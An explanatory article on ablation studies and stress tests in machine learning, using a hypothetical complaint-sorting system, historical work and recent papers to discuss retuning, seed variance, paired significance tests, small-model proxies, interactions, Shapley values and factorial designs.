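# Ablation studies and stress tests: finding where machine learning models fail, and why

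## What ablation studies and stress tests measure

In an ablation study, a researcher removes, disables or replaces one part of a machine learning system and measures how much worse (or occasionally better) it performs. In a stress test, the researcher keeps the system the same but changes its inputs, for instance to misspelled text or photographs from an unfamiliar camera, and checks whether it still behaves as it should. Engineers use both because the usual measure of quality, an average score on a set of test examples, is little help in finding where or why a system fails.

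A hypothetical retailer receives complaints through a web form, and software sends each one to the billing, delivery, faulty goods or account access department. A spelling corrector first cleans up the text. A retrieval step then searches an archive for the five most similar past complaints and attaches them, along with the department that handled each. Finally, a model reads the new complaint and the five attached examples and picks a department.

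### Training, testing and the average score

To train the model, a program runs it on past complaints for which staff have recorded the right department, compares its answers with theirs, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make errors rarer. The starting numbers and the order of the examples are usually random. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so training again with a different seed produces a slightly different model.

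Because a model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, engineers keep some examples out of training and test on those. If the retailer sets aside 2,000 complaints at random, the model's accuracy on this held-out test set is a fair estimate of its average accuracy on further complaints of the same kind. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats such a score as a contract about aggregate performance on future data from the same source as the training data. The score doesn't measure performance on particular kinds of complaint or on data from other sources.

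A held-out set from the same source as the training data can't show how a model will perform on data that differs from what it trained on. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and the retailer will face one as soon as it launches a new product line or opens in another country. A held-out set can also share a quirk with the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. Held-out images from the same collection have the same ink, so relying on it raises the model's score. But a model meant to help with diagnosis will be used on lesions that doctors haven't marked yet.

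An aggregate score can hide failures even when the data distribution does not shift. Suppose the complaint sorter scores 95% and every customer sends one complaint. The retailer would see the same score whether the errors were spread evenly across all customers or the system failed on one particular 5% of them, perhaps because those customers mix two languages in a sentence. If overall accuracy is A and a group makes up a share p of the test set, the group's accuracy must be at least 1 − (1 − A)/p, or zero where that expression is negative. With A at 95%, a group that makes up half of the customers must have at least 90% accuracy, and a group of one fifth at least 75%. Accuracy could be as low as 50% for a group of one tenth, and zero for a group of one twentieth or smaller.

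### Components and conditions

A system's score depends on its components and on the conditions under which it is tested. A component is any part of the system that an engineer can vary, such as a neural network layer, a training step, a portion of the training data, a tool or a prompt. A condition is any property of the input or the surroundings that can vary while the system stays fixed, such as the language of a complaint, its length or the number of typing errors in it. Performance is then a function, score(C, E), of the components C and the conditions E. A published accuracy figure gives the value of that function for one set of components and one set of conditions.

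Ablation changes the first argument of score(C, E). The effect of a component is score(C, E) − score(C without that component, E). A stress test changes the second argument. The tester picks conditions E′ and compares score(C, E′) either with score(C, E) or with a level that the system is supposed to reach. Each method holds the other argument fixed so that a difference in score can be traced to the one that changed. If the retailer installs a new spelling corrector in the week the Christmas rush begins, and accuracy falls, the cause could be the corrector, the seasonal complaints or both.

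The experimenter partly chooses where a system ends and its surroundings begin. The archive of past complaints is a component in a study of what retrieval adds, but when testing how well the sorter works with an archive two years out of date, it is more natural to treat the archive's age as a condition. Either choice works as long as the experimenter states it and keeps to it.

A stress test needs both unusual conditions and an expectation that the result could contradict. D'Amour and colleagues define stress tests as evaluations on specially designed inputs that can falsify an explicit statement of how the model should behave. They call this statement a contract, an idea they borrow from earlier work by Jacovi and colleagues. For example, a contract might say that a misspelling that leaves the meaning clear should not change the department. The tests they review score subgroups separately,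 score the model on shifted data, or edit single examples and check how the output changes. Feeding the sorter strange text may be a good way to get ideas, but the sorter can't pass or fail unless someone has decided beforehand what the right behaviour is.

### From brain lesions to speech recognition

The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means the removal or destruction of tissue. Researchers have used it to learn what parts of the brain do for more than two hundred years, according to *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018). *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of methods for studying the inside of neural networks, explains that investigators in such lesion studies assume a region is involved in producing a behaviour if damage to the region leads to a deficit in that behaviour. The deficit alone does not show what the region contributes. For example, cutting a radio's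 power cord silences it, even though the cord does not pick up the station.

Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, applied the term to computer systems in a tutorial on speech understanding that he gave in 1974 and published in 1975. At the time, American research groups were partway through a five-year effort to build programs that could follow connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors of meaning below 10%. Systems such as Carnegie Mellon University's Hearsay-II combined many separate sources of knowledge, and it was hard to tell how much each one contributed. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken et al., 2025) summarises Newell's argument that engineers often do not understand well what each part of a system contributes, even when they have designed every part deliberately, and that removing parts is a practical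 way to find out.

Hütten and colleagues' own experiments support Newell's point. They damaged parts of DETR, a neural network that locates and labels objects in photographs. From its designers' published results, they had predicted that the attention layers in the decoder, which produces the detections, would be the most sensitive to damage, and those in the encoder, which processes the image, the least. Instead, damage to the encoder's attention layers did the most harm.

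Newell's condition for using the method was that the system degrade gracefully, meaning that it keeps working, if less well, with a part missing. If every removal causes total failure, the experimenter cannot tell an important part from a trivial one. Recent definitions still include this condition; *Cross-Model Comparative Loss for Enhancing Neuronal Utility in Language Understanding* (2023), for example, specifies that the model left after a removal "should continue to work". In the complaint sorter, the corrector and the retrieval step meet the condition, since the model can read raw text and work without precedents. The model does not, because without it the sorter cannot choose a department. An engineer can instead replace the model with something crude, such as a rule that sends every message containing "refund" to billing, and measure how much better the model performs than the rule.

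Paxton (1976), in *Experiments In Speech Understanding System Control*, ran a more thorough experiment than removing parts one by one. It covered four design choices in a speech system, including whether to work through an utterance from one end or outwards from "islands" within it, and whether to let context influence which hypotheses the program pursued first. Each choice had two options, and Paxton ran all sixteen resulting versions of the system on 60 simulated utterances. This design shows what each choice does and whether its effect depends on the others. How to organise the many sources of knowledge in a speech system was still an open question a year later, when Walker, Erman and colleagues (1977), a group that included Paxton, listed it among the topics for a conference panel in *Speech Understanding and AI/AI and Speech Understanding*.

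In the editorial *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, Langley (1988) wrote that machine learning researchers can experimentally control a wide range of factors, which brings the field closer to physics and chemistry than some other empirical sciences. Langley recommended running a system with and without a given component and, separately, varying the characteristics of the domain to study the effect of "nurture". Varying both is important because a component may add nothing under the conditions of one test and a good deal under others. A single comparison is therefore not enough to support Langley's claim that a component which does not aid the overall learning process "can be safely omitted".

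Researchers now use the term more loosely than Newell did. Hütten and colleagues found the label "ablation study" on experiments that tune settings, reroute information inside a network, or perturb the input image, though perturbing the input is closer to a stress test than to a lesion. They also observe that researchers often run these studies after the fact to justify a design, by showing that a new module yields a measurable benefit. That motive is worth remembering, although it does not make the measurements wrong. Other researchers stay closer to the surgical meaning and damage networks that are already trained. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) does this with two networks. It draws on animal research, including a study that removed certain neurons from the visual cortex of cats and revealed their role in the development of ocular dominance (the tendency of cells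 to respond more to one eye than the other).

### One question of each kind

Suppose the retailer wants to know how much the spelling corrector improves accuracy on the complaints it normally receives. Its engineers build a second version without the corrector, retrain the model on uncorrected text, and score both versions on the same 2,000 held-out complaints. If the full system gets 91% right and the reduced one 90%, the corrector adds about one percentage point on this mix of complaints, with this retrieval step and this model. Even that estimate is uncertain, because one point is only 20 complaints, and retraining with a new seed might change the number of correct answers by as much.

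The corrector could still matter a lot to some people. If 80 of the 2,000 complaints are badly misspelled and the corrector fixes the sorting of 20 of them, it adds one point overall but 25 points for the people who wrote those 80. The same one-point gain could also come from small gains on ordinary messages that outweigh harm to the misspelled ones. The ablation also doesn't test whether the sorter handles misspelled complaints acceptably, because neither version had to meet any standard on them.

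The retailer needs a stress test to find out whether the sorter still chooses the right department when a customer types carelessly on a phone. The engineers copy the 2,000 test complaints, swap a few letters in each copy while keeping the meaning clear, and run the full system on the copies. If accuracy falls from 91% to 74%, they know that swapped letters can make this system choose the wrong department even when the meaning is clear. The test doesn't show why. The corrector may turn mistyped product names into ordinary words, the retrieval step may fetch the wrong precedents, or the model may be bad at reading its input. The 74% also doesn't predict the system's accuracy next month, which depends on how many customers type like that. If the system had passed, the engineers would have learned that it can handle swapped letters, but not whether it can handle dropped words or dictated text.

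Running the reduced version on the misspelled copies as well completes a small table. Both the system and the figures are invented.

| | Complaints as received | Same complaints with added misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 91% | 74% |
| Without the spelling corrector | 90% | 80% |

The corrector raises the score by one point on ordinary complaints but lowers it by six on misspelled ones. Neither the original ablation (the left-hand column) nor the stress test (the top row) shows that six-point drop.

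### Whether, where and why

It takes different evidence to show whether a system fails, under which conditions it fails, and which component is responsible. People who discuss reliability often treat these three questions as one.

Whether the sorter fails depends on both its score and the standard for acceptable performance. An accuracy of 74% may be tolerable if staff can redirect a misrouted complaint in seconds, but unacceptable if the complaint sits unread for a month. Someone has to set the standard, preferably before seeing the result, because no experiment can supply it.

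To find the conditions under which a model fails, testers change one condition at a time and compare the results. The retailer may notice from its records that the sorter does badly on complaints sent from phones. But those complaints are probably shorter as well as worse spelled, and they may come from younger customers who buy different things. Adding misspellings to otherwise unchanged complaints isolates the effect of spelling. D'Amour and colleagues found that models with equal test scores can respond differently to a stress test even if they come from the same training procedure, so a condition that makes one model fail may not make another fail.

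Responsibility is the hardest of the three to establish, and the one people most often read too much into. In the table, removing the spelling corrector raises accuracy on misspelled complaints from 74% to 80%, so the corrector causes some of the loss. But the system without it still does ten points worse on those complaints than on the originals, so engineers shouldn't blame the corrector for the whole loss just because the test uses misspellings. An ablation under the failing condition can assign part of a loss to a component, but it can't explain how the component causes that loss. To find out, the engineers would have to read the complaints that the system sent to a different department once they removed the corrector. They may find that the corrector has been rewriting "ruoter" as "rotor", in which case giving it a list of the retailer's product names might work better than removing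 it.

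## Removing a component and retraining the model

Most ablation studies in machine learning remove a component and retrain the rest of the system from scratch. Retraining lets the remaining parts adapt, so the study compares a system built with the component to one built without it. A later section covers a different experiment, switching off part of a network that is already trained.

### The procedure

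The study starts with a claim that its result could contradict. "Retrieval helps the complaint sorter" is too vague, because almost any result would support it on some metric. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, a tutorial for new researchers, Krishnamachari (2026) recommends choosing one primary metric before running anything and keeping to it. The retailer might claim that attaching five past complaints raises accuracy on held-out complaints by at least two percentage points. A smaller gain may not justify the work of maintaining the archive.

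Next the engineers should list everything they changed, even changes that seem routine. If they added retrieval, deleted duplicate complaints from the training data, and trained for twice as long, any of the three could account for the gain.

Researchers then decide what takes the place of each component they remove, and this choice can change the conclusion. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) gives an example using a recurrent highway network, which processes text one word at a time, with 10 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). Its training used variational dropout, which randomly blanks out some of the network's internal signals so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. The network's test perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 63.5. With no replacement for variational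 dropout, perplexity rose to 71.7, which makes the technique look valuable. With a different kind of dropout in its place, perplexity was 63.0, about the same as before, so the network needed some dropout between its layers but not variational dropout in particular.

Replacements are at least as common as removals. In *AblationBench*, Abramovich and Chechik (2025) collected 230 ablations from 83 machine learning papers and found that 59% modified a component and 41% removed one. A replacement can also keep the model's size constant. Removing a layer makes a network smaller, which alone may make it perform worse, so Melis and colleagues compared their architectures at the same total number of parameters.

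The engineers then retrain every version from scratch with several seeds and retune each one on the same budget. They score all versions on the same held-out items, which nobody has used for tuning, and report each difference with its margin of error. Most problems arise in the retuning and the margin of error.

### Taking one out or putting one in

A leave-one-out ablation removes one component at a time from the full system. An add-one-in ablation starts from a bare baseline and adds one component at a time. Both designs need n + 1 versions of the system for n components, but they can give quite different figures for the same component's effect.

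Suppose the complaint sorter gets 84% right with neither the spelling corrector nor retrieval, 87% with only the corrector, 90% with only retrieval, and 91% with both. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. Leave-one-out measures a gain of one point from the corrector and four from retrieval, while add-one-in measures three and six. Neither pair adds up to the seven points gained by using both, probably because retrieval also helps with some misspellings, since the archive contains past complaints with the same ones.

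An engineer who wants to simplify an existing system needs the leave-one-out figure, and one who is deciding what to build first needs the add-one-in figure. If two components do the same job, leave-one-out will show no loss from removing either one, but an engineer who therefore removes both will damage the system. (The next section covers such interactions, and Shapley values, which average over every order of adding the components.) Add-one-in is only as informative as its baseline, since almost anything improves a bad enough system, and Krishnamachari warns that a favourable comparison with a strawman is worth almost nothing.

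### Why the reduced system needs its own tuning

Hyperparameters are settings that engineers choose before training begins, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. The best values depend on what else is in the system, and engineers normally tune them with the new component in place. If they then remove the component and retrain with the same values, those values may not suit the reduced system.

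The resulting error always favours the component. Write C for the full system, C′ for the system without the component, and λ for the hyperparameters, with λ* the best values for C. The careless comparison gives

score(C, λ*) − score(C′, λ*),

whereas the fair one gives

score(C, λ*) − max over λ of score(C′, λ).

Reusing λ* for C′ makes the measured effect of removing the component larger by the amount that C′ would gain from its own tuning. That gain can't be negative, because the tuner could also pick λ* for C′. In practice, the measured gain may be too high or too low, because the search can miss the best settings and test scores can be noisy.

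Settings tuned for one setup can perform much worse in another. Melis and colleagues tuned an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, on a collection of newspaper text called Penn Treebank. When they trained it with those settings on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was 76.3. Tuning the same design on Wikitext-2 itself lowered the perplexity to 65.9. This ten-point improvement is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three architectures they compared on that data at the same size. They changed the data rather than removing a component, but the same problem can arise in an ablation because settings tuned for the full model may not suit the reduced one.

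"Equal budget" usually means the same search method, the same number of trials and the same ranges for the settings that the versions share. *Mogrifier LSTM* (2019) introduces a modified LSTM and compares it with the standard one in this way. The same automatic tuner set seven hyperparameters in both models, plus two that exist only in the modified one. Those two give the new design extra ways to fit the validation data, which is hard to avoid when a component has its own settings. Full tuning also takes a lot of compute. Melis and colleagues needed thousands of evaluations before their tuner converged. Researchers without enough compute for that often retune only the most sensitive setting, typically the learning rate, which removes some of the bias.

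### When the credit moved

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that researchers too often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, when just one change may be responsible for the improvement. They suspected that peer review encourages this, because reviewers reward technical novelty and a carefully tuned old method doesn't look novel. But they called ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding a method, and pointed out that robustness checks and reading a model's errors can also help.

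By 2017, published results on Penn Treebank suggested that newer architectures had overtaken the LSTM. An LSTM with 28 million parameters had a test perplexity of 69.0, compared with 65.4 for a recurrent highway network with 24 million and 64.0 for NAS, an architecture found by automated search, with 25 million. Melis and colleagues gave all three designs 24 million parameters and tuned them with the same automatic tuner. The LSTM reached 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2.

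The LSTM's lead over NAS is modest, and on a third dataset the LSTM and the highway network were almost level. Melis and colleagues concluded that the three designs have similar capacity, and that the apparent differences came from how easily each one trains and how well researchers had regularised it, using methods such as dropout to discourage memorising. They couldn't rule out that their set-up favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it thoroughly, which left less to gain. Such imbalance is hard to avoid, since researchers spend much more time tuning their own designs than the baselines.

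Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found a similar problem in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from a reward signal. They studied TRPO and its successor PPO, two algorithms that try to stop any single update from changing the agent's behaviour too much. PPO does this by "clipping" the quantity it optimises, and researchers widely credited clipping for PPO's better results. But the standard PPO code also contained nine other changes that the PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate.

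Engstrom and colleagues first tested four of these details in all sixteen combinations on two simulated walking tasks. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each combination and trained with five seeds. Three of the four (reward scaling, the lowered learning rate and the way the network's starting values are set) were necessary for the highest rewards within the range they searched. They then tested each algorithm with and without the details. Each figure below is an average reward over at least 80 trained agents.

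| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| TRPO without them | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |

The usual comparison was between PPO with the details and TRPO without them, and there PPO scores higher by 501 on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. When neither algorithm has the details, PPO scores 56 lower on Walker2d and only 99 higher on Hopper and 88 higher on Humanoid. Adding the details to PPO raises its score by 557, 371 and 132 respectively, a larger effect than changing the algorithm on all three tasks.

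The row for TRPO with the details calls for some caution because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but used the standard program's combination for PPO. The extra tuning may partly explain TRPO's large win on Humanoid. The case against clipping as the main source of PPO's gains doesn't depend on this row.

### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Training a large language model once for every candidate component is too expensive, so developers run their ablations on small models and use the best-performing option in the large one. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as routine for data teams at leading AI companies. The components are often choices about the training data, such as whether to filter for quality or remove duplicates, and how much program code to include. Together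 these choices make up a data recipe. The practice works only if the ranking of recipes on small models holds on large ones.

The most extensive public check of whether small models predict which training data will work better in a larger one is *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025). They trained 1,050 models, using 25 data recipes, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Some recipes were leave-one-out ablations of an existing collection, for example without its code or without its Reddit posts. For each pair of recipes, they checked whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Results at 150 million parameters predicted the better recipe for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That leaves roughly 60 of the 300 pairs wrong, although many of those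 are probably between recipes that perform almost equally well.

How well small models predict also depends on the test. Magnusson and colleagues could predict the winner on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with a tiny fraction of the full compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, their predictions were no better than chance until they used at least partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models. Small models fail almost every item on some hard benchmarks, which leaves no differences to compare. On two programming benchmarks, the researchers instead measured the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which raised the accuracy of their predictions from near chance to about 80%.

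Wang and colleagues identified the tuning problem as another cause of wrong rankings. Researchers usually train every small model with identical hyperparameters for fairness, but the team that trains the large model will tune its hyperparameters to the chosen data. Wang and colleagues trained a model with 125 million parameters on a web collection called DCLM and, separately, on a version with more duplicates removed. The original DCLM did better at one common learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one, though a comparison at either rate alone would have seemed fair.

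Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate at least thirty times lower than usual. The reasoning starts from a single training step. If η is the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss on the training data, g_val the gradient on the validation data and H the curvature of the validation loss, the step changes the validation loss by approximately

−η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg.

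The first term measures how far the training data pushes the model in a direction that also helps on the validation data. When η is tiny, this term dominates, and it reflects how well the two datasets match. At ordinary learning rates, the second term can outweigh it and reverse the order of two recipes. Across 23 recipes, the ranking from a 125-million-parameter model trained at a tiny learning rate correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from fully tuned 1-billion-parameter models. Wang and colleagues' proof that the method works covers only a simplified class of models, so the evidence for real language models comes from these experiments. They also ranked recipes by loss rather than by benchmark scores, so their correlation doesn't contradict the 80% in DataDecide.

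Better settings can't help when the best choice changes with model size. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, studied how many times to repeat a scarce collection of text during training. On a mathematical collection, 16 repetitions beat 8 for a model with 50 million parameters. At 80 million parameters, 8 repetitions did better, and at 520 million they lowered the loss by about 0.52 nats compared with 16, which means a perplexity about 40% lower. Training with 8 repetitions also needed half as many tokens (words or pieces of words).

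Wang and Kanamori suggest testing a shortlist of repetition counts on the larger model instead of only the best count from a smaller one. They trained models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, fitted a line to how each count's disadvantage changed with size, and kept the three counts predicted to do best. On medical papers and court decisions, the shortlists included the best of seven counts at both 200 and 520 million parameters. At 520 million, reusing the best count from 80 million would have been 0.85 and 2.49 nats worse than using the best count, respectively. They estimate that using the shortlist takes about 66% less compute than testing all seven counts at 520 million.

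In DataDecide, by contrast, eight methods of extrapolating from several model sizes did no better than ranking recipes at one size with the same compute. This is probably because repetition hurts more as models grow, so its effect follows a trend that can be extrapolated, while most differences between data recipes follow a weaker trend.

An ablation on a small model can also miss a benefit altogether. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports differences between architectures at 8 billion parameters that were barely visible in runs with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. For example, Canon layers, small additions that pass information between neighbouring tokens, saved about 30% of the training tokens at the larger size. An engineer who had tested them only at the smaller size could easily have discarded them. Other gains do carry over. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale,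 but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) retests a gain that earlier researchers had found in models of up to 1 billion parameters, and finds that it persists in models of up to 7 billion. All of these models are small compared with the largest commercial ones, so the case for trusting small-scale ablations there also relies on extrapolation.

### How large a drop means something

Suppose a system gets 80% of 1,000 test items right. If the items are a random sample, the standard error of that score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such independent scores is √2 times as large, about 1.8 points. If the ablated version scores 79%, the 95% interval for the effect of the removal runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 2.5, so the one-point drop shows very little. With independent samples, each version would need about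 12,300 items for a drop that small to reach the usual threshold for significance.

Ablation studies can do much better, because both versions answer the same items. The items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, and only the disagreements matter. Let b be the number of items that only the full system gets right, and c the number that only the reduced system gets right. Out of n items, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

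√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

If b is 30 and c is 20, the drop is one point with a standard error of 0.7, which is still inconclusive. If b is 15 and c is 5, the drop is still one point, but the standard error is 0.45, so the result is just significant. Two unrelated systems with 80% accuracy would disagree on about 320 of the 1,000 items, which again gives a standard error of 1.8 points. Researchers should therefore save the result for every item, since two overall percentages aren't enough to calculate the paired standard error.

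This test establishes only that two particular trained models differ. The claim in an ablation study is usually about the component, and retraining either version with another seed would give a different model. Testing on more items doesn't reduce this variation between training runs. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run and wrongly treats them as a million independent observations. Similarly, a researcher can learn a lot about one trained model from 1,000 test answers, but much less about the procedure that produced it.

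Variation between seeds can easily exceed the effects that researchers report. When Magnusson and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed, they found standard deviations of up to two points of accuracy. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and each version is trained k times, seed variation alone produces a standard error of s√(2/k) in the difference between the two versions' mean scores. With s at two points, that is 2.8 points for one run each and about 1.3 for five. Even fixing the seed may not help much. Melis and colleagues retrained models with the same seed and found almost as much variation as with different seeds, because their hardware didn't always add numbers in the same order. They treated only perplexity gaps of at least 1.0 as reliable.

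Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds, which is realistic for a complaint sorter but rarely for a large language model. Pairing can help here too, if both versions in each comparison use the same seed. Wang and Kanamori trained twelve such pairs at 520 million parameters, in two batches of six, and 8 repetitions beat 16 in all twelve. If the two counts were equally good, all twelve results would point in the same direction about once in 2,000 such experiments.

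Testing many components also raises the chance of a false finding. At the 5% level, a useless component has a 5% chance of appearing to matter. If a researcher tests ten useless components independently, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.5% for each of the ten, the overall chance falls to about 5%, but the researcher will miss more real effects.

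The tests in an ablation study usually aren't independent, because they all compare against the same full system. If that system had a lucky training run, every component will look useful. This is quite likely, since the full system is often the best of many versions the developers tried. When Melis and colleagues retrained their best models with new seeds, the original validation scores were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns. Retraining the full system with new seeds before comparing any ablation against it removes most of this advantage.

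### Language models that plan ablations

Designing an ablation study takes judgement, and researchers have begun to test whether language models can do it. *ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,500 examples drawn from 807 papers on language processing. In each, a model receives a paper's background, method and main results and must design an ablation study of one named component. Experts rated the designs from 1 to 5 for importance, consistency with the paper and soundness. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, averaged 4.11, against 4.80 for designs by human experts. The widest gap was in consistency with the paper, where the model scored 4.00 and the experts 4.93. Typical failures included contradicting the paper's baseline and removing only part of the named component.

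Abramovich and Chechik set a harder task, in which the model reads a paper through the end of its method section and has to choose which components to ablate. In a second task, the model has to identify ablations missing from a conference submission, with the reviewers' requests as the answer key. In a 2026 revision of the benchmark, the best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations on average across the two tasks. Models were better at suggesting components to remove than at proposing sensible replacements, for which they often just varied a hyperparameter.

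Ten doctoral students scored 0.66 on the first task, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. The score combines how many of the real ablations a plan includes with how much of the plan is correct. The students each picked one paper from a set of fifteen, presumably one they felt comfortable with, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated. An answer key made from published ablations could also penalise good ideas that weren't in the original paper. Abramovich and Chechik checked this on 105 of GPT-5.4's suggestions. They found that 58 matched the key, and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable.

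Automatic grading of ablation plans is less trustworthy than human grading. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, a language model acting as judge gave human experts and the leading models nearly identical marks, although human raters saw a clear difference. Across 14 judge models, the highest correlation with human ratings of individual designs was 0.48. Human feedback was more useful. Experts criticised 20 poor designs by GPT-4o in at most 50 words each, and after GPT-4o revised them, their average rating for soundness rose from 2.0 to 4.6.

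## Components whose effects depend on one another

Suppose the retailer moves its complaint sorter to a cheaper model, which sorts only 70% of complaints correctly. Customers often refer to products by model number, so the engineers try two remedies: a glossary of product names in the prompt, and a lookup step that fetches the catalogue entry for any product a complaint mentions. Accuracy rises to 80% with either remedy alone and 81% with both. (These figures are invented.) Each remedy identifies the product, so adding the second helps little once the first is in place.

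By leave-one-out, each component is worth one point, because removing either takes the score from 81% to 80%. By add-one-in, each is worth ten.

Conversely, two components may work only together. Suppose the engineers give the model a tool for searching past complaints and an instruction that explains when to use it. The model never calls the tool without the instruction, and the instruction is useless without the tool. The score is 70% with neither, 70% with either one alone, and 80% with both. Each component's effect is zero when measured by add-one-in and ten points when measured by leave-one-out. The two leave-one-out effects add up to 20 points, twice the actual gain.

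Write v(S) for the score of the system with the set S of optional components, and v(∅) for its score with none of them. For two components A and B,

leave-one-out effect of A = v(AB) − v(B)

add-one-in effect of A = v(A) − v(∅)

interaction of A and B = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

The interaction between components A and B equals A's leave-one-out effect minus its add-one-in effect, so it measures how much A's effect changes when B is present. A negative interaction means that the components overlap, and a positive one means that they work better together. When the interaction is zero, both designs give the same effect for A.

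The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, is a component's contribution averaged over every order in which the components could be added. With two components there are only two orders. The glossary adds ten points if it comes first and one if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 5.5. For n components, the formula is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

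where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain component i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

| | Glossary and lookup | Tool and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 70 | 70 |
| First component alone | 80 | 70 |
| Second component alone | 80 | 70 |
| Both | 81 | 80 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 1 | 10 |
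| Add-one-in effect of each | 10 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each | 5.5 | 5 |
| Interaction | −9 | +10 |

Shapley values always add up to the total gain, here 11 and 10 points, so they work well for dividing credit, but they're less useful for deciding what to change. No change to the sorter has an effect of 5.5 points, since removing the glossary lowers its score by either one point or ten. The Shapley values in the two columns are also almost the same, although the retailer could safely drop either the glossary or the lookup but not the tool or the instruction.

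### Running every combination

A full factorial design tests every combination of components. If each of k components can be on or off, the design needs 2^k versions of the system. Four components require 16 versions, as in Paxton's speech experiment and Engstrom and colleagues' study of PPO, and ten require 1,024.

The main effect of a component is the average score of the versions that include it minus the average score of the versions that don't. Every version contributes to every main effect, so with four components and 16 runs, each main effect compares eight runs with eight others. To get the same precision by removing one component at a time, an experimenter would need eight runs of the full system and eight of each of the four reduced versions, or 40 in total.

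Main effects and Shapley values both average a component's effect over combinations of the other components, but they weight those combinations differently. With five components, a main effect gives equal weight to all 16 combinations of the other four. A Shapley value averages over random orders of adding the components, in which each component is equally likely to take any of the five positions. Adding the component to the bare system and adding it last therefore each get a fifth of the weight, compared with a sixteenth each in a main effect.

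A full factorial also measures interactions among three or more components. A three-way interaction is the change in the interaction of two components when a third is switched on. Interactions are harder to measure precisely than the effects of single components, because even a two-way interaction is calculated from four scores, each with its own error. If those errors are independent and equally large, the two-way interaction's standard error is twice that of a single score.

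### Running half of the combinations

A fractional factorial design runs only some of the combinations, chosen so that the main effects remain separate from one another. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, used one to study a language-model agent that writes input files for scientific simulators. Their main test used GEOS, which simulates processes underground such as the storage of carbon dioxide. They added four components to an existing coding agent:

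- R, a search engine for the simulator's documentation and examples
- S, a check that stops the agent from finishing until its files are valid
- X, the same check as a tool that the agent can call while it works
- M, a page of notes about the simulator that always stays in the prompt

The experiment covered eight of the 16 combinations, those with an even number of components switched on. Each combination was run three times on 17 tasks, and the files were scored from 0 to 1 for similarity to a correct set.

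| Components on | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.910 |
| R, S | 0.857 |
| R, X | 0.893 |
| R, M | 0.885 |
| S, X | 0.917 |
| S, M | 0.919 |
| X, M | 0.921 |
| R, S, X, M | 0.885 |

The four versions with R average 0.880 and the four without it 0.917, so the main effect of R is −0.037. The other main effects are +0.011 for X, +0.008 for M and −0.008 for S. Estimated from the spread between repeated runs, the standard error of each effect is roughly 0.009, so only the harm from R is clearly larger than the noise.

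Running only half the combinations confounds some effects, meaning that the data can't be used to separate them. Let r be +1 when R is on and −1 when it is off, and define s, x and m in the same way. All eight combinations have an even number of components on, so r·s·x·m = +1. Multiplying both sides by x·m gives r·s = x·m, because each variable squared is 1. The interaction of R and S is estimated by comparing the runs where r·s is +1 with those where it is −1. The interaction of X and M is estimated by comparing the same two groups, so the two estimates are always equal. The interaction of R and X is confounded with that of S and M in the same way, and the interaction of R and M with that of S and X.

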